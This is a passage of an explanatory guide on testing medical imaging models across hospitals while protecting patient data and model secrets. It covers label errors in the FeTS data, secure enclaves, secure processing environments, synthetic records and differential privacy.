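A low score can also result from bad labels. After the challenge, 16 FeTS institutions shared the images and reference outlines of 1,201 patients, and an organiser found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%). Some outlines were empty or very inaccurate, and some scans were duplicates. In 43 cases, the annotators had marked blood as tumour, probably because both look bright on one type of scan.

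Excluding the faulty cases didn't significantly change the results. The organisers suggest this is because the training data contained some of the same errors. If so, a model could have learned to mark blood as tumour and been scored as correct at every institution that made the same mistake. Testing the model at more hospitals wouldn't reveal the error if their annotators made it too.

A hospital can look for bad labels itself, without moving any images, by comparing the labels with the output of a strong model. In the FeTS data, the 20% of cases with the lowest agreement contained 54.4% of the major errors. A doctor could then review the suspicious cases. The hospital shouldn't simply delete them, because some will be the model's mistakes, and removing those would inflate the model's score.

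For the second FeTS study, MLCommons has also considered letting a central pool of experts label images remotely. In another of its tools, a trained model draws a first outline and the local expert corrects it. This saves time, but experts may leave the model's subtler mistakes uncorrected, and the test would then favour similar models.

### Protecting the model's secrets

Federated evaluation protects the hospital's data by sending the developer's model to the hospital. Someone there could copy the model, or use it to reconstruct some of the records it was trained on. The 2023 version of MedPerf left developers to deal with these risks themselves.

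A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, can hide both. It is a part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted while a program runs, so even the machine's operator can't read it. Before the patient data become available, the hardware proves cryptographically that it is running the approved code, a step called attestation. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MedPerf became available in such enclaves on Google's cloud in August 2026 and that brain-tumour researchers were already using them.

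If the hospital uses Google's machines, the records leave the hospital, even if nobody can read them there, so it again has to consider the rules on transfers. An enclave can also run on the hospital's own premises. MLCommons describes a trial of this kind, in which a digital contract limits how anyone can use the dataset, and the contract and the enclave verify each other before each test.

Enclaves don't help anyone explain a poor result. Mitchell mentions a model that was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another, which is too low to deploy it there without further work. If the developer can't see the images and the hospital can't examine the model, finding the cause of such a drop is harder than in an ordinary external test. The parties should probably agree beforehand on what each may inspect if the model fails.

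The same technology can help prevent contamination in language models. Google DeepMind (2026) describes "double-blind" evaluations, in which an enclave keeps the test questions from the model's developer and the model's weights from the tester. The developer then can't train later models on the questions.

### Working inside a secure environment

In a *secure processing environment*, the tester logs in to a controlled workspace and analyses the records there, but can't download them. Holders of data permits will use this arrangement under the European Health Data Space.

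*Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps for users. The tester can propose an environment in the permit application and should check early that it can handle the analysis, which for an imaging model would include having suitable graphics processors. The records inside may be pseudonymised, but the health data access body must confirm that any results are anonymous before they leave the environment. When the work is finished, the data must be deleted or archived as the permit specifies.

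This option allows almost every check in the earlier sections. The tester can open the misclassified X-rays, notice a tag, count how often it occurs with each diagnosis, erase it and run the model again. Federated evaluation allows only the checks that someone programmed in advance.

The main obstacle is getting the results out. Suppose the access body blocks any figure based on fewer than ten patients. A random sample of 200 of the X-rays would include only about five untagged diseased patients, so the sensitivity for that group couldn't be released. A tester who expects such a rule should ask for a larger sample of the rare groups in the original application. Blocking small groups doesn't always protect privacy. If one approved table covers 200 patients and another covers 199 of the same people, subtracting one from the other reveals the result for the missing patient.

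A developer that wants to bring in its own X-rays and compare them with the hospital's needs a permit that explicitly allows the two datasets to be combined. Someone who needs only counts can make a *data request* instead, and the access body will do the analysis and return anonymous statistics. For example, a table of diagnoses by scanner might reveal a spurious correlation without the tester seeing any patient records.

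The environment prevents downloads, but the tester still sees individual patients' records and could remember or photograph them. Protection therefore depends on contracts and penalties as well as software.

Environments like this already operate in parts of Europe, but the common rules are unfinished. *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum requirements that are not legally binding and don't prescribe a specific technology. Its requirements for running one analysis across several environments are tentative because this is still an active area of research. For some time, then, a company testing a model in five countries may have to work in five separate environments.

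### Synthetic records

Synthetic records describe patients who don't exist. A generator learns the patterns in real records and uses them to produce new records. For a table of ages, blood tests and diagnoses, the generator can be a statistical model that estimates how the columns vary together. For images, it is usually a neural network, such as a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to real images, then makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

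Under Article 4a, a tester may have to explain why synthetic records aren't good enough. The answer depends on what happens to the correlation under test. Suppose a hospital trains a generator on the 1,000 tagged X-rays and produces 500 synthetic images of sick patients and 500 of healthy ones:

| What the generator does | Accuracy of the tag-only model |
|---|---|
| Reproduces the tags in the original proportions | 95% |
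| Leaves out the 50 exceptions | 100% |
| Adds tags at random | 50% |
| Draws no tags | 50% |

Generators tend to learn common patterns better than rare ones, so there is a serious risk that synthetic data will leave out the exceptions. A generator can also introduce a new correlation. If a developer trains one network to generate images of sick patients and another to generate images of healthy ones, each may leave its own faint traces, and a model could use those traces instead of the lungs to tell the two sets apart.

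The usual measures of quality can miss these problems. For images, a common one is the Fréchet distance, which compares the features that a pre-trained network finds in the real and synthetic sets:

d² = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_s are the average features of the real and synthetic images, Σ_r and Σ_s describe how those features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A small distance means the two sets are similar overall. But a tag in the corner may hardly affect the features, and 50 missing exceptions may hardly affect the averages.

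Another test is to train a classifier to tell real images from synthetic ones. An AUC near 0.5 is taken as a good sign. Suppose the generator leaves out the exceptions, which make up 5% of the real images, but is otherwise perfect. The best possible classifier would recognise the exceptions as real and guess about the rest, so its AUC would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. The synthetic data would look excellent on this test even though it lacks the two groups that would expose the shortcut.

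Averages can hide privacy leaks in the same way. In a *membership inference* test, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular patient's record was used to train the generator. If the attacker is certain about 10 of 1,000 patients and has no idea about the others, the AUC is only about 0.505, but those 10 patients have lost their privacy. They are likely to be unusual cases, because a generator that reproduces a rare patient well may have memorised that patient. A tester should also look for synthetic records that are unusually close to a real one.

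The best way to check whether synthetic data can replace real data in a test is to score several models on both, group by group. It would help to include a model known to rely on the tag. If its accuracy on untagged sick patients is 0% on real images and 60% on synthetic ones, the synthetic set can't be trusted to expose that shortcut. But this check requires the real records, and anyone with access to them could usually test the new model on them directly.

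If the generator learned from the developer's own hospital records, the synthetic images contain no information about any other hospital, and testing on them is at best another internal test. Synthetic records are more useful for checking that software works before a hospital runs it on real patients' data. MedPerf's example containers can come with synthetic samples for this purpose. Synthetic images are also useful for testing a known artefact, because a developer can generate equal numbers of images with and without it.

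### Adding noise to the results

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one patient from published results. Let M be a procedure that turns a dataset into a result, with some randomness. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one patient's record and any set of possible results S:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, including one patient's record can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely. This limit holds whatever else an attacker knows, so it also restricts what someone can learn by subtracting one table from another.

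Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many patients in a group the model diagnosed correctly. Changing one patient's record can change this count by at most 1. The hospital can therefore meet the definition by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell-like curve, with a scale of 1/ε = 2. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × 2, or about 2.8 patients, however large the group is. Dividing by the size of the group gives the effect on accuracy. The table compares this with the ordinary uncertainty from testing a limited number of patients, for a model that is 80% accurate:

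| Patients in the group | Privacy noise (percentage points) | Sampling error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The noise added to protect privacy barely changes an accuracy figure based on 2,500 patients. With 25 patients, the noise is larger than the sampling error, and the published accuracy could easily be 20 points too high or too low. The noise and the sampling error are equal at about 50 patients. Shortcuts show up in the small groups, so the noise most distorts the results a tester needs to find them.

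Publishing more results increases the noise in each one. If a hospital breaks down the same patients by tag, scanner, age and sex, each patient appears in four tables and the values of ε add up. Keeping the total at 0.5 limits each table to an ε of 0.125, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 11.3 patients, or 45 percentage points for a group of 25. A tester should therefore choose one or two suspected artefacts in advance and use the whole allowance on them.

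Combining results from several hospitals reduces the effect of the noise on the accuracy estimate. Suppose ten hospitals each have 25 untagged patients with the disease. If each hospital adds its own noise, the noise in the combined accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. If they use a secure method to add up their counts and then add noise once, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 points. However, a failure at a single hospital would not show up in the combined figure.

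### Which checks each option allows

The last row of this table applies when a hospital adds noise to the results of a test on real patients, which it can do with either federated evaluation or a secure environment.

| Option | External score | Scores by group | Masking and edits | Inspecting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public archive | Yes, if the model hasn't trained on it | Only for details the archive kept or the images show | Yes | Yes |
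| Federated evaluation | Yes | Only for details each hospital recorded | Only if programmed in advance | Only by the hospital's staff |
| Secure processing environment | Yes | Yes, but results for small groups may have to stay inside | Yes | Yes, inside the environment |
| Synthetic records | No | Only if the generator reproduced the groups | Yes, for known artefacts | Yes, but the generator may have caused them |
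| Results with differential privacy | Yes, for large test sets | Unreliable below about 50 patients, at ε = 0.5 | Average effects in large groups | Not from the published results |
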